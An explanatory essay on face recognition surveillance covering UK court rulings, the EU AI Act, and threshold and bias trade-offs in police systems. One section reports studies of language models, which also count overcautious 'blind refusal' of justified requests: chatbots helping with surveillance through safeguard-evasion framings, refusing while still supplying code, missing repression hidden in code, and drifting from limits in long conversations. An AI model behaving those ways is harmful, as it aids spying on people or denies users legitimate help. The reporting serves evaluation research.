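Some limits don't need a classifier. British Transport Police, for example, instantly delete unmatched face templates, which doesn't require software to assess whether a traveller is innocent. If no other record of the face survives, nobody can later use the system to find out who was there, whatever their reason. Building in such protection from the start, instead of relying on rules about use, is called privacy by design.

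Never collecting the data is safer than deleting it, because deletion works only if somebody keeps the code running and no copies exist. If staff only need to know when the concourse is dangerously full, a beam across each entrance can count people without recording their faces. At the real stations, the force may keep the ordinary footage for weeks, and software could produce new templates from it. Deleting the original templates therefore makes identifying a traveller slower, but still possible.

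The people who own a system can also change it. A software update could make the cameras start keeping templates, with no visible change to passengers. Replacing the beam with a camera would mean buying and fitting new equipment, which somebody is likely to notice. A design limit therefore restricts the staff who use the system daily more effectively than the organisation that controls it.

A limit built into a system's design allows no exceptions. If a child went missing an hour ago, an officer may want to know which exit she used, but the software has already deleted the template that might have shown it. A written rule could allow an exception for her case, but the system would then have to keep everyone's data, and the protection would again depend on people following the rule.

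Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, mention a different kind of design limit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed to supply its models to the US Department of War. The agreement bans mass domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting, and it relies on contract terms and on keeping the models in the cloud to enforce those bans. Keeping the models in the cloud does much more to enforce the targeting ban than the surveillance ban, because a model that runs only on distant servers can't guide a drone that has lost its connection but can still read a million private messages.

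### Rules written for language models

It is hard to design limits into a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because the knowledge that helps a shopkeeper place cameras also helps someone spy on a tenant. Companies therefore write down what a model should refuse to do and train it to comply. Training can turn a rule written as a hard constraint into a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must never produce an unsafe answer. If training only subtracts points for such answers, the model may still produce a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful.

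Between March and May 2026, Hussain and Vincent tested how ChatGPT handles surveillance requests by sending it 110 of them through the public website. The requests covered seven kinds of task, including planning camera networks, writing monitoring software and profiling individuals. Half were plain requests, and half used known ways of getting round safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 others, or 66.4% overall. The plain requests are more worrying because making them takes no skill.

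ChatGPT also sometimes declined a request but supplied working code or design advice in the same answer. Two automatic graders that researchers commonly use rated the refusals that came with code as harmless overall, so a company that counts refusals could easily miss the problem.

Hussain and Vincent stress that their rates, including the 66.4%, describe only the requests they tested, which they developed by trial and error to see what the model could produce. The figure doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps people who want to spy on others. One person graded the answers, although grades from two language models mostly matched, and the website didn't show which version of the model was answering. The study also graded whether ChatGPT helped, which can differ from whether it broke a rule, because some of the requests, such as one for a large face recognition system, could have come from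 an airport.

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios involving mass surveillance, censorship and other abuses of power. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. When Hall instead asked for routine changes to software whose code plainly showed an authoritarian purpose, all five models complied almost every time. ChatGPT, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

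This resembles the problem with Arkin's governor. A rule against helping with repression has no effect if the model doesn't recognise repression in the file it is editing. Language models also did the scoring, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgement. But the gap between direct requests and code is too large for a few scoring errors to explain. Hall also gives the case against expecting models to refuse. A request to score "citizen engagement" might come from a repressive state or an ordinary council, and the model often can't tell which.

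According to Free Systems, the newsletter in which Hall published the test, Anthropic has since adopted it for training and evaluation, and a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better. Training on a test makes better scores on it harder to interpret, so the newsletter calls for new scenarios that developers haven't seen. *The Alignment Tax*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, reports that the more recent Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests on 103 scenarios held back from training, some of which hid the harm in code.

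A model may also keep to a rule at first and then drift away from it. Anthropic tests this with long conversations in which another model plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Claude Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance. Across subjects, reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The added instructions improved its behaviour, so a business that builds on the model without them gets weaker limits than someone using the app. Anthropic had updated the surveillance conversations for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, to keep up with new forms of misuse, so scores from before and after that update are hard to compare.

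Models can also refuse too much. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were absurd or deeply unjust, that were imposed by someone with no right to impose them, or that should have had an exception for the case at hand. The models refused 75.4% of the time, a pattern the researchers call "blind refusal". Suppose a landlord points a camera at a tenant's front door and forbids her to block its view. If she asks how to block it, a model that refuses any request to break a rule will not help her, and the landlord can keep watching who visits her. Training models just to refuse more often would raise their scores on Hall's test but make this mistake more common.

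## How exact legal limits on surveillance must be

Discretion is the freedom that a rule leaves to the people who apply it. Suppose the railway police write a rule that officers may switch on the station's cameras "where useful". That could cover almost any place and day, so the rule hardly limits officers. If the rule instead allows cameras only on the main concourse on Friday evenings, officers have very little discretion. But then they can't use cameras on the footbridge when a gang starts robbing people there, and the rule doesn't require them to switch off the concourse cameras when a demonstration passes through on a Friday evening.

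An exact rule can still allow a great deal of surveillance. "Scan every passenger at every station, always" leaves officers no choice, but it protects no one from being scanned. English judges have mostly considered how exact the rules are, while much of the public argument is about how much surveillance they allow.

### The Bridges case

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, because the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where cameras could be used. Ed Bridges, the Cardiff campaigner who brought the case, lost his separate argument about proportionality.

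The force's watchlists could include suspects, people wanted on warrants, and people of possible interest for intelligence purposes. The last category had no boundary, because police can take an interest in anybody. The force also had no clear criteria for choosing locations. The court didn't need to find that any officer had misused this freedom.

The ruling rests on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". As well as a legal power, this requires rules that are public and understandable, and that let people foresee how they could be affected. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the next major judgment on police face recognition, take their test from an earlier Supreme Court case, under which the scope of a power must not in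 practice be "dependent on the will of those who apply it".

Judges apply this test before they consider proportionality, and a policy that passes may still be disproportionate. A policy that fails violates the right however many criminals the cameras catch, so the test works as a hard constraint. Courts expect more exact rules for more intrusive powers, but they accept that an overly rigid rule can itself cause unjustified interference, as the Friday rule would on the day of the demonstration.

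### The Metropolitan Police's revised policy

On 23 February 2024, police cameras near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black man who volunteers with young people affected by youth violence, to a picture of his brother. The brother was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted they had the right man, but they still questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

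Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court. Carlo feared that the cameras would deter people from protesting. The force then reviewed its policy, accepting that parts of it were unclear and could seem more permissive than intended, and published a new version on 11 September 2024. The claimants withdrew their complaints about the old policy on terms that included a payment to Thompson, and challenged the new one. The judges therefore never ruled on whether the stop was lawful.

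The new policy allows live face recognition in only three situations, which the force calls use cases:

- at hotspots for crime or for missing people
- in security operations that protect major events or critical infrastructure
- where specific intelligence suggests that a person the police are looking for is likely to be at a particular place

It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment. They must first assess whether the deployment is proportionate, including whether it could discourage lawful protest, and they may change or refuse the plan.

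The High Court upheld the policy on 21 April 2026. It had to follow Bridges, so it considered whether the force had repaired the faults the Court of Appeal had found. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges concluded that the rules on who, where and why, taken together, left no room for arbitrary choice. They also rejected the claim that the technology had become materially more intrusive since Bridges, a change that might have required more exact rules.

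Much of the argument was about the phrase "operational experience". The policy lets the force use this experience, along with crime data and intelligence, to decide what counts as a crime hotspot. The claimants thought the phrase too vague, since an officer could cite experience for almost any choice. The judges read it more narrowly, as the evidence-based experience of the whole force and not one officer's hunch. They added that the public would expect the police to use specialist judgement here.

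This reading makes the rule more exact, because a commander who sends the cameras somewhere on a hunch now breaks the policy as the court has interpreted it. But an outsider can detect the breach only if the force records what the experience was. A note that "officers know this area to be a problem" could be based on ten years of case files or on one sergeant's opinion.

The claimants also argued that the police could in practice choose almost any busy part of London. They relied on a mathematical analysis of the reach of the policy's criteria by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research. The court refused to admit his reports because they dealt with the policy's geographical reach and the technology's effectiveness, not with lawfulness. In the judges' view, a power can be broad without being arbitrary. They noted that the number of passers-by is not a criterion for deployment, that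 quiet places can qualify as hotspots and that many busy places don't.

 

The judges were right to separate breadth from arbitrariness, but the two are harder to separate in practice. If 200 places meet the criteria for a hotspot and the force has cameras for five, the criteria rule out the rest of the city, but the force must choose among the 200 on some other basis. The legal test concerns what a power depends on "in practice", so the number of qualifying places seems relevant, even if it couldn't settle the case.

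The claimants didn't argue that live face recognition is always unlawful, that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its statutory equality duty. They didn't contest the use of cameras at major public events either. The ruling therefore shows that the force's rules are clear enough, but it doesn't settle whether scanning crowds at these events does more good than harm.

It also has little bearing on what happened to Thompson. Even when police follow the rules about whom to put on the list and where to place cameras, officers may still press someone who isn't on it for his fingerprints after they have begun to doubt the match.

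### The government's plan

The High Court was judging a policy that the police had written and could rewrite themselves. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agrees with the government that the existing framework gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a specific law for England and Wales that would require police use of face recognition to be proportionate and "intelligence led". According to the announcement, this means that police could use it only when officers believe "wanted people could be present in an area".

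That wording is weak because about ten listed people pass through the invented station every day, so officers there could truthfully say on any morning that wanted people could be present. The Metropolitan Police's third use case is much stricter, requiring specific intelligence that a particular person is likely to be there. The wording comes from an announcement, and the bill itself may require reasonable grounds for the belief or a link to a named person. Without a requirement like these, the new law could constrain the police less than the policy the High Court upheld.

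The plan also includes independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, a binding code of practice for the police and a separate code for businesses. A new watchdog would take over the work of existing oversight bodies, check compliance and, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. An injunction comes after someone has noticed a problem, and the announcement doesn't name who would authorise a deployment beforehand. Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, notes that a police officer of at least superintendent rank currently makes that decision.

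The Home Office consultation drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and the government did not treat them as representative of the public. The Home Office's formal response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), reports support for a specific law but disagreement about its form. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) calls for legislation with a short list of legitimate purposes, on the European model, and for independent authorisation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against copying the European law, whose safeguards the civil liberties group considers vague and easy to evade.

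Opinion research doesn't settle the disagreement. In a survey for the Home Office, 88% of people found it at least sometimes acceptable for police to use live face recognition to locate suspects. That figure doesn't distinguish people who would allow it only for murderers from those who would also allow it for shoplifters.

William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, had asked for a stricter scheme. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (Webster, 2026), he proposed that Parliament prohibit any activity the law does not list, and that an independent regulator approve high-risk uses in advance. *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026), published on 17 November, welcomes the government's direction but lists seven matters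 that lack detail, including how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a given technology is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. Webster had also seen practice differ between forces, as one would expect when each force interprets broad principles for itself.

### The European list

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 starts from a ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited police from using live biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

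- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence on a list of serious crimes, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

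The list of crimes includes murder, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery. These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law permitting them, and a country may allow only some of them.

A court or an independent authority whose decisions are binding must approve each use in advance and limit its duration, its area and the people sought. In an urgent case the police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data and results.

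The difference from the British plan is clearest in specific cases. The European column below shows what applies if national law permits the exception and a court has approved the search.

| Person sought | British plan | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing child | Probably allowed, as safeguarding | Allowed |
| Murder suspect | Allowed if proportionate | Allowed if strictly necessary |
| Man wanted for shoplifting | Allowed if proportionate | Banned |
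| Man under a court order to avoid his former partner | Depends on the meaning of "wanted" | Banned unless he poses an imminent threat |
| Registered sex offender obeying his conditions | Depends on the meaning of "wanted" | Banned |

The case of the man under a court order is the best argument for discretion. If his former partner commutes through the station, a camera that recognised him might protect her, but the police may have no evidence of an imminent attack. A legislature can't foresee every such case. Under the British approach, a commander could weigh the danger to her against the burden on other passengers.

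The last row shows the drawback of that flexibility. The Home Office reports that at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 had to account for themselves but were not arrested. It is hard to describe all 86 as "wanted", even if some people will think the seven arrests justified the stops. Yet the government presents the operation as a success in the same announcement that promises to limit the cameras to wanted people.

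Article 5 leaves room for judgement too. In a large capital, a terrorist attack is arguably always foreseeable, so much depends on how strictly a judge reads "genuine". The ban covers only live identification, and police who search recorded footage later face looser rules. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them, so an intelligence agency could run cameras in the same square without breaching it. These gaps give Statewatch's criticism some force, but the list still limits police, who would have no exception to rely on if they wanted to scan for shoplifters.

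The list would not necessarily have spared Thompson either. It includes grievous bodily injury, so his brother's suspected offence could have qualified. Prior approval might have helped more, because a judge could have asked why the police needed cameras to find a man who was already on bail.

### When purposes widen

A system that people accept for one purpose is often used for others. In October 2026 the Home Office published a policy on live face recognition for immigration enforcement. *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (Dispute Index, 2026) reports that the policy covers administrative enforcement (action under civil immigration powers), which can affect people who are not suspected of a serious crime.

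The English test for discretion does little to prevent this. An immigration agency could write an exact policy that names the ports, defines the watchlist as everyone whose permission to stay has expired and requires a senior official's signature. Officers would have little room to act arbitrarily, so the policy could well pass. Article 8 allows the state to interfere with private life only for certain aims, but these include public safety, the prevention of disorder and the country's economic well-being, and a government can fit immigration control under them. The remaining limit is proportionality, which the claimants in Thompson's case did not raise.

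The proposed British law might stop the expansion if it defined "wanted" as wanted for a crime. If it leaves the definition to a code of practice, ministers may be able to widen it without a new Act. The consultation proposed that the law also cover law enforcement by Border Force, which runs border checks. Covering such agencies would put them under the watchdog's oversight but also confirm that they may use the technology.

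The European list looks stronger because it omits overstaying a visa, so police could not use live face recognition to hunt for overstayers as criminal suspects. But the ban in Article 5 might not cover civil immigration checks. It applies only to law enforcement, which the Act defines by reference to criminal offences and threats to public security, and an immigration authority could argue that it is dealing with neither. Under the Act's preamble, border control areas also do not count as publicly accessible places. Data protection law would still apply.

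Webster would close this gap by regulating surveillance regardless of who carries it out, including councils and shops. He points out that the police own very few of the camera systems whose footage they use, so rules for the police alone would miss much of the surveillance. He wants the permitted uses set out in secondary legislation, which ministers draft and Parliament rarely rejects, so that the rules can keep up with technology. This is a weakness in his scheme, because the same procedure would make it easier to add new purposes.

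Surveillance can also widen in purpose when agencies reuse data collected for something else. The consultation proposed letting law enforcement agencies search other public records, which could include photographs people supplied to get a passport or driving licence. Gikay (2026), in a response from Brunel University, recommends that the level of authorisation depend on the risk of searching such databases. This would make each search harder to approve, but every licence holder's face would still be searchable.

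Exact rules do not protect people from bad records. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, warns that errors in immigration data could lead to people being wrongly flagged, and wants openness about the data before officials use it to target anyone. If a database wrongly shows that a woman's permission to stay has expired, the software can recognise her correctly and officers can follow every rule but still stop her when she has the right to be there.

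## Where to set the alert threshold and whose errors count

Even a law that specified exactly whom the police may look for would not set the alert threshold. Whoever enters it in the settings at the hypothetical station decides, perhaps without noticing, how many mistakes are worth making to find one more person.

### The price of one more find

Suppose 20 of the day's 100,000 faces belong to people on the watchlist, and the police can choose between two thresholds. At the lower one, the true-positive identification rate is 90% and the false-positive identification rate is 0.1%. At the higher one, the rates are 80% and 0.01%.

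| Threshold | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| Higher | 16 | about 10 | 62% |

At the lower threshold, the system finds two more people and produces about 90 more false alerts. A commander who chooses it treats one extra find as worth at least 45 false alerts, while choosing the higher threshold treats it as worth no more than 45. Her choice implies one of these judgments, even though she may never have thought about the figure.

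At the lower threshold, the software correctly raises no alert for 99.9% of the people who are not on the list. But only one face in 5,000 belongs to a listed person, so about six alerts in seven are wrong.

The same calculation works for any pair of settings:

false alerts per extra find = (rise in false-positive rate × people not on the list) ÷ (rise in true-positive rate × listed people who pass)

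At the station, the lower setting adds (0.09% × 99,980) ÷ (10% × 20), or about 45, false alerts for each extra find. This ratio can change even if the threshold doesn't. On a day when only two listed people pass, it is about 450. The police could cause a similar rise by adding people from the other end of the country until the watchlist was ten times longer, since those entries would produce false alerts but hardly any finds. A threshold that a committee approved for one watchlist may therefore be a poor choice for another.

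With a single threshold, the police also accept the same risk of false alerts for everyone they are looking for, whatever the crime. Many people would accept 45 false alerts to find a man who has killed someone, but far fewer would accept that many to find a shop thief. The police could keep two lists with different thresholds, but they would then have to say openly that they are willing to trouble more strangers to find a killer than to find a thief.

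The harm from false alerts varies too. If an operator glances at a false alert and discards it, the traveller never knows. The 45 false alerts could mean 45 glances or 45 encounters like Shaun Thompson's near London Bridge, and it matters a good deal whether the same people keep having such encounters.

### The Police National Database

British police had to make this choice for the Police National Database, which combines records from forces across the country. In a retrospective search, investigators submit a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from security footage or a phone, and the software looks for similar faces among about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month.

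The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test, commissioned by the Home Office, of the software, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, then searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the collection held another picture of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match above the threshold was a mistake.

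| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate, everyone | False-positive rate, Black women | False-positive rate, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Nearly all the errors for Black people came from searches for women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Only 60 Black women took part, so their true rate could easily be several points higher or lower, but the gap is much too wide to be due to chance. Young people also had a much higher false-positive rate than people over 41.

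These errors can make a suspect of someone in the database who looks like the person in the crime-scene picture, whom the police have not found. The person wrongly matched is usually of the same sex and ethnic group as the person pictured. The National Physical Laboratory calculated each group's share of mistaken top matches at a threshold of 0.70, assuming police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests but would make up 9% of the mistaken top matches. Asian men account for 7% and would make up 27%, while white men account for 69% and would make up 29%. These shares only illustrate the problem, because the test collection held equal numbers of each group and the real database doesn't.

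A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives for every group, and with them the inequality in who was wrongly matched, but the software then failed to find people in some groups more often than in others. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. Among Black men, it found only 83%.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Citing internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The same documents include an acknowledgement that the higher threshold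 had significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex.

The fall from 56% to 14% means that, at 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 searches that used to give investigators a lead would give them none. The laboratory's figures also give the forces some support. Suppose investigators run 1,000 searches, and in half of them the wanted person is in the database. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 would find about 35 more of those people and add about 14 false leads, far fewer per person found than any option at the station. Lowering it further to 0.70 would find only four more people and add about 150 false leads.

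The average obscures differences between groups. The first of those two steps added no false positives in searches involving white men, while in searches involving Black women each extra find came with about one false lead. In actual use, the number of false leads per extra find was probably much higher for everyone, because the national database is about a hundred times the size of the test collection and a bigger collection contains more chance resemblances.

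The forces' complaint also counted possible matches as leads whether they were right or wrong, so the fall to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads investigators lost. In the laboratory, even the strictest setting kept 92% of the true matches. Either most of the lost leads were wrong, or crime-scene pictures are so much worse than the laboratory's that correct matches also score badly. The first explanation would weaken the forces' complaint and the second would support it. Forces could have told them apart by checking how often the lost leads had turned out to be the right person.

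Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked Wilding and Boffey whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. For any one piece of software, the answer may be close to yes, but some of the bias came from the software's age. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* compares Cognitec's 2018 update with a version the company submitted for testing in 2024. The false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. The police had to choose between bias and lost leads partly because nobody had bought the newer version.

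### The official reply and the inspection

In its published reply, the Home Office stresses that at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the collection. It adds that the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office does not give the threshold in its reply, and officials refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what it was. In the laboratory's test, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gaps between groups are wide. If police use a threshold in that range, the 99% figure and the bias come from the same setting.

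The Home Office also answered that trained staff check every match before anyone acts on it, and that it had bought a replacement algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the replacement, made by Idemia, for a new national matching service. According to the Home Office, police can use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. That is an improvement, because the old software offered no such setting without missing more people. But someone still has to choose one of those settings and keep it when investigators ask for more leads.

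Hardly anyone outside government and the police could have objected to the reversal when it happened. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the Home Office didn't publish the test until December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the problem only a week before publication. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the late notice disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

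By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee the forces, attributed the lack of evidence of individual harm more to "luck" than design. The lack of reports is also weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because a person whom police question and release may never learn that software suggested their name.

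In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces, published its findings on retrospective facial recognition searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some investigators' checks were weak and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Keeping those photographs also raises the error rate because it makes the collection larger.

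CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), on the website of a company that sells face comparison software, gives the inspectorate's figures for the year to March 2026. Police ran 291,341 searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match, up from 56% before the threshold was raised in 2024. The two percentages may not cover exactly the same searches, and better pictures could explain some of the difference. But if they are comparable, police now get a possible match more often than they did before the attempt to reduce the bias.

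### Essex: two tests and a setting of 55

Essex Police faced a similar decision with live cameras. The force began using software from the Israeli company Corsight in August 2024 and later commissioned tests from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory.

Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that Cambridge researchers tested the system by having 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. The system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. It correctly identified men more often than women and was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black participants than people from other ethnic groups. Mistakes were rare, but four of the six people it misidentified were Black, while Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If the six had been picked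 at random, the chance of four or more being Black would have been about 1 in 27. The researchers also thought chance was an unlikely explanation.

The laboratory ran the same company's software on footage from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which volunteers walked through the crowd. At a threshold of 55, the software found 89% of the volunteers, far more than in Chelmsford. The weather was bright, and the organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera. These conditions probably explain some of the difference, and a force that advertised the 89% figure would overstate how well its vans performed in practice.

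The two tests disagree less on ethnicity than the headlines suggest. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software found 94% of the Black men and 86% of the white men, a difference in the same direction as Cambridge's. The laboratory judged that the variation across its six groups could be chance, but this doesn't show that the groups were equal. The gap between Black and white men is about three times its standard error (a measure of how much chance might have shifted it). That would be fairly convincing if the laboratory had set out to compare only those two groups, but picking the widest of 15 possible gaps afterwards makes the evidence look stronger than it is. More Black volunteers also took part on the day when the software found the most people, which accounts for some of the gap.

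The evidence on false alerts is thinner. At a threshold of 55, with a large watchlist of 180,000 faces, the laboratory recorded seven false alerts from three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man). Seven alerts are too few to show whether the groups differ. At 50, it recorded 21 false alerts from ten people, and the difference between groups was significant, with rates of 1.71% for Black volunteers, 0.20% for Asian volunteers and zero for white volunteers. An earlier laboratory test of another company's software, which the Metropolitan Police use, produced a similar imbalance at low thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

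These errors recur for the same people. Each volunteer made about ten passes, and those who looked like someone on the list set off the alarm more than once. A woman who resembles someone on the list and commutes through the station could be wrongly flagged every week, while most travellers never would be. The average error rate for her ethnic group understates how often it happens to her.

The laboratory accepts a difference between groups if it is too small to matter to the people affected, and, like British Transport Police, uses a false alert rate of 0.1% as a guide. By that standard, the software at a threshold of 50 is inequitable with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, because the expected rate for Black women is 0.267%. With a watchlist of 1,800, the expected rate is 0.027%, and the software passes at the same threshold. The shorter list produces fewer errors, but Black women fare no better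 relative to white women. Whether the system is then fair depends on whether one objects to the number of mistakes or to who suffers them.

According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force received the Cambridge report first and paused its deployments while it waited for the laboratory's report. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the ICO published an audit.

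Essex then asked the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, about the threshold. According to the force's summary of his advice, the results didn't support going above 55, because the cameras might miss dangerous offenders, or going below 50 without an exceptional need. The force could go down to 51, but a gain of "1.7%" in identifications was not necessarily worth ".23%" more false alarms. Essex settled on 55.

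His two percentages, 1.7 and 0.23, are hard to interpret without the laboratory's table. The table has no row for 51, but lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 raises the true-positive rate from 89.3% to 91.7% and the false-positive rate from 0.17% to 0.52%. Lowering it only to 51 would produce most of both increases, so his figures must be percentage points. That means the false-positive rate more than doubles, which isn't clear from ".23%".

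More importantly, 0.23 points is the increase with 180,000 faces on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory notes that this is much larger than the lists police have used in practice, and false alerts fall in proportion to the length of the list. At the invented station, with 20 listed people passing among 100,000, the move from 55 to 51 would have these prices:

| Watchlist | Extra finds a day | Extra false alerts a day | False alerts per extra find |
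|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 faces | 0.34 | 230 | about 680 |
| 18,000 faces | 0.34 | 23 | about 68 |
| 1,800 faces | 0.34 | 2.3 | about 7 |

A commander who would tolerate 45 false alerts per extra find should reject a threshold of 51 with either of the longer lists but accept it with the shortest. The adviser's figures therefore greatly overstate how many false alerts a force with a short list would get for each extra find at the lower threshold. A better argument for 55, which those figures leave out, is that nearly all the additional errors between 55 and 50 fell on Black volunteers. Even if an extra find brought few false alerts, most of them would fall on one group.

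Essex Police also state that neither study found that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people. This is hard to reconcile with the results in Chelmsford, where four of the six people the cameras misidentified were Black, or with the laboratory's results at a threshold of 50. A fairer summary would be that false alerts were rare and mostly affected Black people, and that the laboratory test at 55 produced too few false alerts to measure the difference between groups.

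Later results sound much better. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) covers 22 deployments at a threshold of 55. Cameras scanned more than 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, with no reported false positives. At the laboratory's rate, a list of 1,800 would be expected to produce about six. The force may have used a shorter list or been lucky. However, officers intervened after only 143 of the alerts, and it is difficult to know whether the other 30 were correct if nobody spoke to the person.

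Police can also make an error rate look smaller by choosing what to divide by. Bot Mutiny reports that in a five-month trial in Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts. That is about one mistake for every 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 arrests. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes the way the police calculated their rate. Neither trial could count the listed people who walked past unrecognised, because nobody knew they were there. Only a test with volunteers, such as the one in Chelmsford, can count those misses.

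### Being better at finding one group

Essex stopped its cameras because of a finding about correct alerts. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, told Wilding and Booth that an offender passing the cameras was more likely to be identified if he was Black. It isn't obvious whom this wrongs, since a man wanted on a court warrant has no right to escape arrest just because the software is worse at recognising other people.

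He does have a complaint about unequal treatment. Suppose 100 wanted Black men and 100 wanted white men walk past, and the cameras find 94 of the Black men and 86 of the white men, as the laboratory's rates would predict. The police catch all 94 Black men lawfully, but eight of them would have gone free had they been white. People would object in the same way if a council put speed cameras only in the streets where one ethnic group lived, even if every driver it fined had been speeding. The arrests also enter police records, which may influence whom the police put on the next list.

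The advantage is reversed for victims. A woman whose violent former partner is Black gets slightly more protection than one whose former partner is white. If the list holds missing children, the software serves Black families best. The same difference in accuracy can therefore burden a group or benefit it, depending on why the police are looking for someone.

Both kinds of unfairness are reasons to improve the software for the people it misses, rather than to make it worse at finding Black men, which would leave more offenders free without helping anyone else. Corsight has told Essex that it has reduced the disparity. Adjusting the threshold is a less satisfactory remedy, because treating wanted men more equally this way means wrongly flagging more women who aren't wanted. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 narrowed the gap between Black and white men from about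 eight points to five, but it raised the false-positive rate for Black women from 0.83% to 5.02%, while the rate for white women stayed at zero.

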